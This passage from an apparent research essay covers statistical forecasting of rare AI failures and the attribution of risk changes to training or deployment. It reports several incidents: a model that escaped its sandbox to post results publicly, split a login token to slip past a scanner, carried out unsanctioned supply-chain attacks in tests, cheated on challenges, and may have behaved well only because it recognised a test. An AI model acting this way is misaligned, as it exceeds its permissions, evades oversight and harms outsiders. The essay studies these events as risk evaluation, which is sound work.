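A safety margin that only raises forecasts makes sense if most errors are too low, as the large ones were in OpenAI's test. But Jones and colleagues' line forecasts for the worst query were more often too high than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum split the line method's error into parts to show how the method can forecast too high or too low.

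### The rank, curvature and occupancy terms

The method gives each test task a score for how close the model came to failing, fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends the line to rarer tasks. Write M for the number of tasks in the test and N for the number in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum measure rarity by "depth". A score that one task in n exceeds has depth y = log n, so a one-in-1,000 score has depth 6.9, and each further factor of ten adds 2.3. If q(y) is the true score at depth y, the method assumes that q is a straight line from the edge of the test, at log M, out to log N. The error is then approximately

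forecast − highest score in deployment = T + C − G,

and a positive total means that the forecast was too high.

T, the rank term, is noise from the method itself, and it would exist even if the true tail were perfectly straight. In a test of 1,000 tasks, the method treats the highest score as the level that one task in 1,001 exceeds, which gives it a depth of 6.9. Its real depth varies from test to test and averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or 7.5. The top score therefore tends to be too high for the depth the method gives it, so the line rises too steeply and the forecast comes out too high. In symbols, T = q′(log M) × ξ, where q′ is the slope of the true curve and ξ is a random number with the same distribution for every model. With ten fitted scores and a large test, the averages are:

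| Deployment size ÷ test size | Average of ξ | The average forecast fits a deployment this many times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.53 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | 9.6 |

Individual forecasts vary widely around these averages. With 44 test tasks and 891 in deployment, ξ averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of about 3.1, so a forecast can easily be too low even when the tail is straight. A developer that compares ten candidate models and releases the one with the lowest forecast also tends to pick a model whose rank error was negative.

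In later data, rank errors would go in both directions and average slightly high over many forecasts. A developer can remove the average error by reading the line at a slightly smaller depth. In the example with 44 test tasks, this lowers the mean square of ξ from 10.4 to 7.3, and changing the forecasting method can't get it much below 5. Schwarzer and Niekum advise against keeping the upward bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on details of the test. They would instead add a chosen margin to an accurate forecast.

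The curvature term C depends on the model. It is proportional to −q″(log M), so its sign depends on which way the true curve bends at the edge of the test. In the earlier two-point example, the score rose by 0.405 between the one-in-100 query and the one-in-1,000 query, and a straight-line forecast gave the one-in-100,000 query a 1.7% probability of failure. If each further tenfold increase in rarity instead raises the score by 20% more than the one before, the true probability is 4.3% and the forecast is too low. If each raises it by 20% less, the true probability is 0.6% and the forecast is too high.

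If the tail is curved, later scores would drift further from the line with each tenfold increase in the number of tasks. A developer can check for this before release by using a tenth of the test to forecast the highest scores in the whole test. Longer tests help with many tails because the line then starts further out, where the curve is often straighter. Fitting the line to more scores from the same test reduces noise but can increase the error from curvature, because the added scores come from more ordinary tasks.

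### A failure mode that the test never included

G, the occupancy term, is zero or positive, so it can only lower the forecast. It applies when deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of task that the test lacks.

Suppose an agent usually handles files safely but often deletes the wrong ones when two people are editing the same folder, and one task in 30,000 involves such a folder. The chance that a 1,000-task test contains no such task is (1 − 1/30,000)^1,000, or 97%. The chance that a 100,000-task deployment contains at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/30,000)^100,000, or 96%. The chance that the test contains none and the deployment contains at least one is 93%.

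If the agent has a 50% chance of deleting the wrong files in such a task, and the earlier line describes all its other tasks, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 tasks is 1.7%, while the true probability is 50%. The gap in scores is ten times the slope q′. The rank term usually pushes the forecast up, but here it would add only about twice the slope to the score, raising the forecast to about 6%.

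In the other 3% of tests, the 1,000 tasks include a shared-folder task, and the forecast is too high. That task's score is so far above the rest that it makes the line steep enough to put the forecast at almost 100%. Counting shared-folder tasks has the same problem. Most tests would put their frequency at zero, and nearly all the others would put it at one in 1,000, which is 30 times too high. Averaged over many tests, these estimates are correct, but a developer usually runs only one test, and its estimate will probably be too low.

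When a test has missed a mode, most scores in later data stay near the line, but a few are far above it and share something that no test task had. Random testing would need about 90,000 tasks for a 95% chance of including the shared-folder case. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which, like importance sampling, makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for this. For example, 500 shared-folder tasks would produce about 250 deletions. Only one task in 30,000 is of this kind, so the deletions add one failure per 60,000 tasks to the forecast. A tester who forgot the correction would greatly overestimate the risk. Williams and colleagues warn that even stratified sampling won't be enough if a new model can do things that nobody asked for in old conversations.

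### Changing the model to fit the forecast

A forecaster that sees only common tasks can't predict failures on a rare kind of task if the common tasks reveal nothing about it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore tried changing the model rather than the forecaster. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small "test" and a large "deployment", measured the error in the line's forecast, and trained the model to reduce that error. They designed both of their main experiments so that the test would usually lack the most dangerous kind of task. The resulting underestimates show how such a gap affects forecasts, but not how often real tests have one.

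In the first experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, receives a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it. Most prompts use moderately effective tricks to extract the password, but about three in 1,000 end in text optimised by an algorithm to extract it. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, but a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. In a version with stricter instructions, the worst deployment prompt for one password had a 38% chance of extracting it, but the forecast was 10.1 orders of magnitude too low. The split between test and deployment prompts was unlucky in that case, and over 200 random splits the root-mean-square error for the same password was 5.3 orders of magnitude.

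Training on 33 passwords reduced the squared forecast error on seven others by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to keep the secret reduced the error by a factor of less than 6, as did adjusting the forecast by its past errors. Both training methods lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

The second experiment uses an agent that crosses an eight-by-eight grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps, and the rest contain none. The test uses 96 layouts, and the deployment uses 1,920. The risk score is how far the agent is expected to fall short of the best possible result. Training for accurate forecasts reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from training the agent to navigate well. After Schwarzer and Niekum also adjusted each forecast by its past errors, the reduction was a factor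 of 52 with forecast training and 26 with navigation training.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard against this and never reshuffled the splits, the squared error in the password game fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%. They therefore blocked any adjustment in their main runs that worked by raising a task's risk score.

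The models had at most 8 billion parameters. Training also needs a set of scored tasks as large as the deployment itself. A developer that already has such a set for its current product can measure much of the tail directly, so the method would mainly help with repeated forecasts for new kinds of task.

### What real prompts look like in the tail

Schwarzer and Niekum also examined WildChat, a public collection of conversations in which they hadn't planted a dangerous kind of task. Whether the forecasts were too high or too low depended on the prompts and on the score.

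One analysis used 5,000 conversations to forecast the extremes of 50,000, on five measures such as reply length and the probability of harmful words. Forecasts were too high on average for four of the five. For reply length, the average error was 1.85 slopes, more than twice what the rank term alone would produce. This is probably because some of these quantities grow more slowly far out in the tail than near the edge of the test. Larger tests, of up to 25,000 conversations, reduced the error towards the rank term for only one measure.

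The other analysis covered only prompts that WildChat marks as toxic, and the score was the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They found no trend with model size. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, there were 250 test prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, and the highest probability in deployment was 3.2%, about 60 times the forecast.

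An offensive first word is a mild failure, and all the prompts came from one collection. Still, this is the best evidence that a forecast can come out too low without anyone deliberately causing it. It also shows that a developer can't assume a method errs in the same direction for every score, because a method that overestimates reply length may underestimate offensive language in the same collection.

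### Losses without a ceiling

The harm from a failure, unlike a probability, may have no obvious upper limit. Suppose that, in the recorded data, one failure in 100 costs more than $1,000 and one in 1,000 costs more than $10,000. Two forecasts fit these points equally well. If losses follow a straight line, they rise by $9,000 each time failures become ten times rarer, so one failure in 100,000 should cost more than $28,000. If losses instead multiply by ten at each step, one in 100,000 should cost more than $1 million.

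The second pattern is a Pareto tail, which is much heavier than the straight-line method assumes. For such tails, the three-part formula leaves an error about as large as the rank term, and longer tests don't remove it. The warning sign in later data is a new worst loss that is many times larger than the old one instead of slightly larger. If the tail is Pareto, fitting the line to the logarithm of the loss corrects the problem.

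The same correction can produce a forecast that is far too high. An agent can't delete more files than it can access or spend more than its account holds, so losses that grow tenfold at first may abruptly stop growing. A forecast of severity should therefore include how much the agent can access, which the developer or customer usually knows.

### Agents that fail together

Many AI agents run on the same model, and some exchange messages. A shared flaw makes failures cluster, even if it doesn't change their average number. If a developer expects an average of one failure a month and failures are independent, the chance of five or more in a month is 0.4%. If failures come in batches of five, as in the earlier example, the chance is 18%. A forecast that assumes independence is then about 50 times too low for a month with five or more failures, though too high for a month with at least one.

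If failures came in batches, monthly counts in later data would vary more than if failures were independent. The variance of the monthly count equals its average for independent failures and is five times its average for batches of five. The developer can forecast the number of batches and their size separately.

A shared flaw can also make a long test much less informative. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw. A developer that has tested three updates, each on a million tasks, has three observations of this risk rather than 3 million, and a 73% chance of having seen only good updates. The chance that at least one of the next twelve updates is bad is 72%.

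Messages are worse, because they can raise the average itself. If each failing agent leads m others to fail, on average, and each of those leads m more, one initial failure becomes

1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)

failures in total, as long as m is below 1. With m at 0.8, there are five failures for every initial one, so a test that ran agents one at a time would give a forecast five times too low. If m is 1 or more, a failure can keep spreading until it runs out of agents, and the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, may have been closer to this case.

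Failures that spread through messages should occur close together in time among agents that can communicate, while a flaw in a shared model should also affect agents that have no contact. Developers can correct the underestimate by testing agents in groups of realistic size, with the communication channels they will have in use. If a developer tests agents in large groups but most customers run them alone, the forecast comes out too high.

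### Users who adapt

Forecasting failures from last month's tasks requires assuming that next month's will be similar. Suppose one task in 10 million contains a wording that makes the model fail 16% of the time. If someone posts the wording online and it starts to appear in one task in 10,000, failures from it become 1,000 times as common, even though the model hasn't changed.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that forecasts of extremes are sensitive to such shifts. When they drew the test prompts in the password game only from the mildest family of tricks and the deployment prompts from the other families, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two sets of tasks can look almost identical by standard measures of similarity and still differ by any amount in their extremes, if the deployment is large enough. A developer therefore can't rule out a large error by showing that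 the test resembles ordinary use overall.

If adaptation is the cause, failures should become more common in the weeks after release and concentrate in near-copies of a few requests. Rerunning the model on its old test tasks should still give the old failure rate, which distinguishes adaptation from a change in the software. The developer can then update the forecast with recent tasks, much as climate scientists have to recalculate risk ratios that become outdated as the climate warms. In the password game, training on splits with the same shift improved the forecasts about as much as training without it, but this required samples of the later prompts.

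Adaptation can also make a forecast too high. Customers stop giving an agent the kinds of jobs it has botched, or take away its permission to delete files. A developer may also act on its own forecast by blocking the worst requests before release, and the low failure count that follows wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong. To score the forecast fairly, the developer has to record what it changed, and should preferably keep testing the unchanged version in isolation.

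### Work that outlasts the test

Agents can now work for days, while many tests stop after a few minutes or hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results on a programming benchmark only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the barrier meant to block outside access, then got through and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into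 two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. OpenAI points out that each step of such a plan can look acceptable even though the whole plan would never get approval.

Persistence alone can greatly increase risk. If each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1% chance of success, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, even if it is no more skilled than an agent that tries once. A test that ended after 50 minutes would have recorded no escape in the GitHub case, and a developer who extrapolated from that rate of zero failures per hour would have forecast zero failures over any number of hours.

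If the test was too short, later failures should cluster at session lengths that it never reached. The obvious correction is to run some tests for as long as customers will run the agent. These tests are expensive, and they also need realistic tools, because simulated software caused OpenAI's largest errors with ChatGPT. OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity.

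OpenAI restored limited access and says it saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It doesn't give the number of sessions or a forecast failure rate, so nobody can calculate how far its evaluations had underestimated the risk or put an upper bound on the remaining risk.

The blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but objects that the fixes mostly target behaviour it had already seen. In terms of the three-part formula, an evaluation built from a past incident adds one missing kind of task to the test but still omits the others.

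Long tasks can produce overestimates too. Suppose an agent fails in one session in 10,000, nearly always in the first hour because it has misread its instructions. Multiplying that rate by 100 to forecast a 100-hour session gives about 1%, but the true risk has hardly changed. A developer can avoid this error by recording when in a session each failure happens. Evaluations built from incidents contain unusually difficult situations, so their failure rates would also be far too high as forecasts for ordinary work.

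### Failures that the judge misses or invents

thezvi also notes that the known escapes were easy to notice because the model was mostly trying to deliver its work, and that nobody may have found out about others. Automated judges have the same weakness. Angell and colleagues warn that their judge makes mistakes, and that a capable enough misaligned model could produce harmful answers that get past it.

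A judge that misses half of all failures halves the forecast, however rare the failures are. But if the true rate is one in 10 million and the judge wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless answers, the forecast is about 100 times too high. People can correct for false alarms by reading every flagged answer, but missed failures are much harder to correct for because they are hidden among millions of unflagged answers that nobody has a reason to read.

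## Whether a change in risk can be traced to training or deployment

Even if a developer caught every failure, it would still have to explain why there were more this year than last. People may attribute the rise to training, because the models are larger, or to deployment, because the models are used more and in different ways. Usually both have changed, so an analyst has to work out how much of the rise each caused.

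### Splitting a rise into use, tasks and model

The number of failures F is the exposure N multiplied by the failure rate r. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so between an old period and a new one

ln(F₂/F₁) = ln(N₂/N₁) + ln(r₂/r₁).

The rate is itself an average over different kinds of task. If a share w_k of the tasks is of kind k, and the model fails on that kind at the rate p_k, then

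r = Σ w_k p_k.

A change in the shares means the mix of tasks has changed, which is due to deployment. If the software and safeguards around the model stay the same, a change in p_k is due to the model.

Suppose an agent does short jobs with a person watching and long jobs on its own. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Invented figures | Old period | New period |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 million | 200 million |
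| Share of long jobs | 10% | 40% |
| Failures per 100 million short jobs | 10 | 4 |
| Failures per 100 million long jobs | 110 | 144 |
| Failures per 100 million tasks of any kind | 20 | 60 |
| Number of failures | 10 | 120 |

Failures rose twelvefold, because use rose fourfold and the rate threefold. In logarithms, use accounts for 1.39 of the total 2.48, or 56%.

Splitting the threefold rise in the rate requires two rates that nobody observed. On the old mix of tasks, the new model would have failed 18 times per 100 million. On the new mix, the old model would have failed 50 times. The result depends on which factor the analyst changes first:

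| | Effect of the model | Effect of the mix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model first | 20 → 18, or × 0.9 | 18 → 60, or × 3.3 | × 3 |
| Change the mix first | 20 → 50 gives the mix; 50 → 60, or × 1.2 | 20 → 50, or × 2.5 | × 3 |

Two analysts can therefore use the same records and correctly report that the new model cut the risk by 10% or raised it by 20%. The new model is safer on last year's tasks and more dangerous on this year's, because it is better at short jobs and worse at long ones. Averaging the logarithms over both orders gives 1.04 for the model and 2.9 for the task mix. This treats the two factors equally, but 1.04 isn't the model's effect on either year's tasks. With five factors, the average would cover 120 orders.

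This problem does not arise for use, but only because the analyst is working with ratios. In absolute numbers, the fourfold growth in use added 30 failures at the old rate but would have added 90 at the new one.

Customers may have handed over more long jobs because the new model could do them, as in Anthropic's mountain guide analogy. If the release caused all of the growth in use and all of the shift to long jobs, it multiplied failures by 12, even though the model's failure rate on long jobs rose by only 31%. The twelvefold rise is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to release the model, while an engineer testing whether a training method made the model less safe should look at the 31% rise.

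### A real rise, split the same way

OpenAI's deployment simulations, which run one model on another's conversations, can supply the unobserved rates. Williams and colleagues published figures that allow a rough split of past changes between training and deployment, assuming each pair of simulated rates comes from the older model's conversations, as the method implies.

Disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 per 100,000 replies under GPT-5.1 to 88.7 under GPT-5.2, a factor of 1.7. In simulations on GPT-5.1's conversations, however, the rate was 56.2 for GPT-5.1 and 37.8 for GPT-5.2. On its own conversations, GPT-5.2 had a simulated rate of 100.3. So the new model multiplied the rate by 0.67 and the new conversations multiplied it by 2.7, for a combined factor of 1.8, close to the real rise. Someone who compared only the real rates before and after the release would have attributed the rise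 to the new model, even though its rate was apparently a third lower on the same conversations.

The two effects can also work in the same direction. For hate, the same calculation gives 0.73 for the model and 0.52 for the conversations, so both lowered the rate.

Conversations from GPT-5.2's time also contain GPT-5.2's own earlier replies, so part of the effect attributed to "new conversations" may come from the model.

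### Rates that move under an unchanged model

A before-and-after comparison uses the old failure rate as the counterfactual, which works only if the rate would otherwise have stayed the same. Suppose a failure rate is rising by 5% a month for unrelated reasons, and a developer releases a model that has no effect on it. The average rate over the 12 months after the release will still be about 80% higher than over the 12 months before, because each month's rate is about 80% higher than the rate a year earlier.

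Williams and colleagues compared how much rates varied from week to week within each deployment with how much they changed from one deployment to the next. For the median category, the variation within a deployment was larger. Above the 75th percentile, the change between deployments was larger, so the biggest changes tended to come with new models. A modest change after a release is therefore weak evidence that the new model caused it, but a very large change is stronger evidence.

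Some of the weekly variation must be chance, because the GPT-5.2 sample averages about 27,000 conversations a week, and a failure with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would turn up only once or twice in that many. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in use. These updates make it harder to tell what users contributed, but they are also changes in deployment, and they altered the product without new training.

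Weekly variation limits what a before-and-after comparison can detect. If the natural logarithm of the weekly rate has a standard deviation of 0.4 and weeks are independent, an analyst who compares the four weeks before a release with the four weeks after it should expect ratios of up to about 1.7 in either direction from this variation alone. Grading more conversations each week wouldn't help, because the rate itself varies. If the rate drifts slowly, so that neighbouring weeks resemble each other, the ratios can be even larger. A developer could avoid most of this problem by randomly assigning users to the old and new models during the same weeks.

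### Causes that grow together

With a long enough record, an analyst might hope to separate the causes by regression. Write y_t for the number of failures in month t and N_t for the number of tasks. A Poisson regression could then take the form

ln E(y_t) = ln N_t + α + β₁C_t + β₂A_t + β₃S_t + β₄R_t,

where C is the training compute behind the models in use, A is how much access they have to tools, S is the strength of the safeguards and R is how readily people report failures. The term ln N_t is called an offset. It has no coefficient to estimate, so doubling the number of tasks doubles the expected number of failures, and the other terms describe the rate per task.

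The effects of these factors are hard to separate because they have all grown together. Suppose compute and tool access, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rise in exact step over two years in which the failure rate triples. Any two coefficients that add up to 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3, then fit the record equally well. Either factor could explain the whole rise. Compute could even have a coefficient of 2.1 and tool access one of −1.0, which would mean that giving agents more tools lowered the failure rate.

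Real covariates don't move in exact step, so the software will return an answer, but a very uncertain one. Statisticians call this collinearity. When two covariates have a correlation of ρ, the variance of each coefficient is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.95 makes the standard errors 3.2 times as large, and 0.99 makes them 7.1 times as large. A coefficient that the analyst could otherwise have estimated to within 0.3 is then uncertain by 2.1 in either direction, which is enough to include every explanation above.

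Leaving out one of the covariates makes the interval narrow again but centers it on the wrong value, because the remaining coefficient also includes the effect of the missing covariate. The same happens if the analyst has no exposure data and drops the offset. In the invented example, the estimated effect of compute would then include the fourfold growth in use as well as the threefold rise in the rate.

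If training and deployment keep growing together, separating their effects on risk takes many more months of data. It is easier to separate them when one changes without the other, such as when a price cut brings in new users without a new model, or when a developer adds a safeguard to a model already in use.

### Choosing the date of a change after looking

A change-point test splits the record at some date and checks whether the failure rate was higher afterwards. If the analyst fixes the date in advance, such as a release date, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. Trying every date and reporting the most convincing one makes a false alarm more likely, because each date is another chance to find an apparent change.

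Suppose five failures fall at random times in a period with constant use and a constant failure rate. The chance that at least one date passes a one-sided 5% test for a rise is 16.5%. Some records pass because they begin with a long quiet stretch, others because two or three failures fall near the end. The chance of a false alarm is higher with more failures on record, because there are more ways to pass. To correct for searching over dates, the analyst can generate many artificial records with a constant rate, find the date with the strongest evidence of a rise in each, and require the evidence at the real record's best date to be stronger than in 95% of them.

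The test also assumes that the rate was constant before the change and constant after it. If the rate rose gradually, the test will often show convincing evidence of a sudden change somewhere in the middle, although none occurred on that date.

Knowing that a failure rate changed doesn't show why it changed. OpenAI's samples of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 conversations begin only 29 days apart. If a failure happens about once a month, nobody can date a change in its rate precisely enough to say which of the two releases it followed. Other developers were also releasing models and tools in the same months.

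### The same tasks with two models

A tester can avoid most of these problems by giving two models the same tasks. A difference in the results then can't be explained by how much people use each model, what tasks they give it, or how readily they report failures. AISI compared GPT-5.6 Sol in this way with its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put the models into simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything the tested model could reach. A model failed the test if it tried, without being asked, to plant harmful code in an outside software project unrelated to its assignment.

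According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, which gives a risk ratio of 4.6 and an attributable fraction of 78% for this test. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the AI model that wrote the scenarios had guidance on which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour.

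The test ran each of 100 scenarios five times, for about 500 runs per model. If all the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 3.2 to 6.7 for the risk ratio and 69% to 85% for the attributable fraction. But five runs of one scenario may not be independent. Broadwater (2026) gives the same caution about repeated answers to one prompt in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. In the extreme case, where five runs carry no more information than one, the interval for the ratio widens to between 2.1 and 10.5, so chance is still a poor explanation for the difference.

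AISI later ran this kind of test on eight models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports 32% for Astra and 7% for Sol, again a ratio of 4.6. This shows that the result is stable, although the same institute designed both tests.

### What else differed between Sol and Astra

Skill may explain part of the ratio. Each run had a limit of 200 turns, and many ended with the model stuck at an early obstacle, so a more capable model would complete more attacks even if it were no more inclined to start them. Astra is much more capable. In another AISI test, where the models were assigned to take over a well-defended simulated company network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. But skill is unlikely to explain all of it. When Sol didn't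 go through with an attack on an outside project, its reasoning mostly rejected the attack as harmful or out of scope, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. The older GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles.

Astra also recognized the simulation more often than Sol, stating in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. A model may attack more readily if it believes its target isn't real, so the ratio could be smaller outside a simulation. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase but can't tell how much. They add that Astra sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real, and that the attacks violated its instructions either way.

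The wording of those instructions greatly affected the attack rate. In the ten scenarios where Astra had attacked most often in early testing, it completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in four of 49, a reduction by a factor of 6.4 (interval about 2.4 to 17). Any customer could add that sentence, and it changed the rate about as much as the change of model did.

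Finally, AISI switched off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks. This is the right choice for comparing models, but customers use models with safeguards. If, say, Astra's safeguards stopped 95% of its attacks and Sol's stopped half, the Astra product would have less than half the attack rate of the Sol product.

### The opposite result on ordinary coding tasks

OpenAI also compared Sol with the newer Astra on a fixed set of tasks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own staff, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. That is a risk ratio of 0.47, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.70 if the flags are independent. However,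 Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for login credentials.

The two comparisons are consistent because, as in the invented example, a model can be safer on common tasks and more dangerous on rare, difficult ones. The overall effect then depends on how often each kind of task comes up. If both sets of rates held in real use and every failure counted equally, Astra would fail more often than Sol overall if more than about one task in 320 resembled AISI's challenges. The failures aren't equally serious, and neither set of rates comes from real use, but the calculation shows how a small share of tasks can determine which model fails more often.

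Other failures in AISI's hacking tests show no clear trend. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 broke the rules of its challenges in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Sol in 12.6%. The cheating rate changed little between GPT-5.5 and Sol, while the rate of attacks on outsiders rose from zero to 6% or 7%.

All these comparisons depend on rerunning the older model under the same conditions. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards generally aren't comparable with new ones, because the company changes its policies, graders and datasets. Someone who compared Sol's score from its original card with Astra's from the new one could mistake the effect of a stricter grader for an increase in the model's danger.

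### Rerunning a single incident

Controlled tests can also help explain a particular failure. Järviniemi and colleagues simulated AISI's July incident, restarting Anthropic's Mythos 5 from the point just before it attacked an outsider's project. They edited the model's notes on its work so far, adding up to 16 statements that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples.

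A lack of information about the target therefore doesn't explain the attack well, and an explicit prohibition would probably have prevented it. The researchers gave similar notes to other models. Most of them also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's later model Opus 5.5, which never attacked in those situations.

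### What the evidence shows about training scale

Comparing successive models doesn't test the claim that larger models are more dangerous. OpenAI attributes what it sees as Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the composition of its pre-training data to how its answers were graded during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. A risk ratio between Sol and Astra combines the effects of those changes with any effect of size or computing power.

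AISI's test of eight models suggests how large the other effects can be:

| Model, oldest first for each developer | Runs with an attack on an outsider |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic: Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic: Opus 5.5 | 0% |

OpenAI's models appear more dangerous with each generation. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rises steeply and then falls almost to zero, dropping by a factor of 200 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Something other than a steady effect of scale must therefore be able to change the rate enormously.

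Better training may explain why Anthropic's later models behaved well, but Järviniemi and colleagues don't think they can conclude that. The later models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, so they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. The researchers suggest that growing capability partly explains the earlier rises in attacks from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to Astra, since the models that mostly gave practical obstacles as their reason for stopping might have attacked more often if they had been able to.

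To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would need to run the same test on models that differ in size and training compute but share their data, training method and safeguards. A few hundred runs per model could be enough if failures are fairly common. Suppose there are four such models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, and the failure rate rises by half at each step, from 2% to 6.75%. With 500 independent runs per model, as in AISI's test, an analyst would detect the trend well over 90% of the time. For a failure that happens once in 10 million tasks, the same study would have almost no chance of detecting a trend without a way to make failures more common.

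Access to evidence is the harder problem. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they lack the training information and experimental data needed to explain the models' behaviour with confidence. A developer could train the smaller models in such a family fairly cheaply, but the largest would cost about as much as a new flagship model, and the developer would have to train it without any of the improvements it had made since training the smaller ones.
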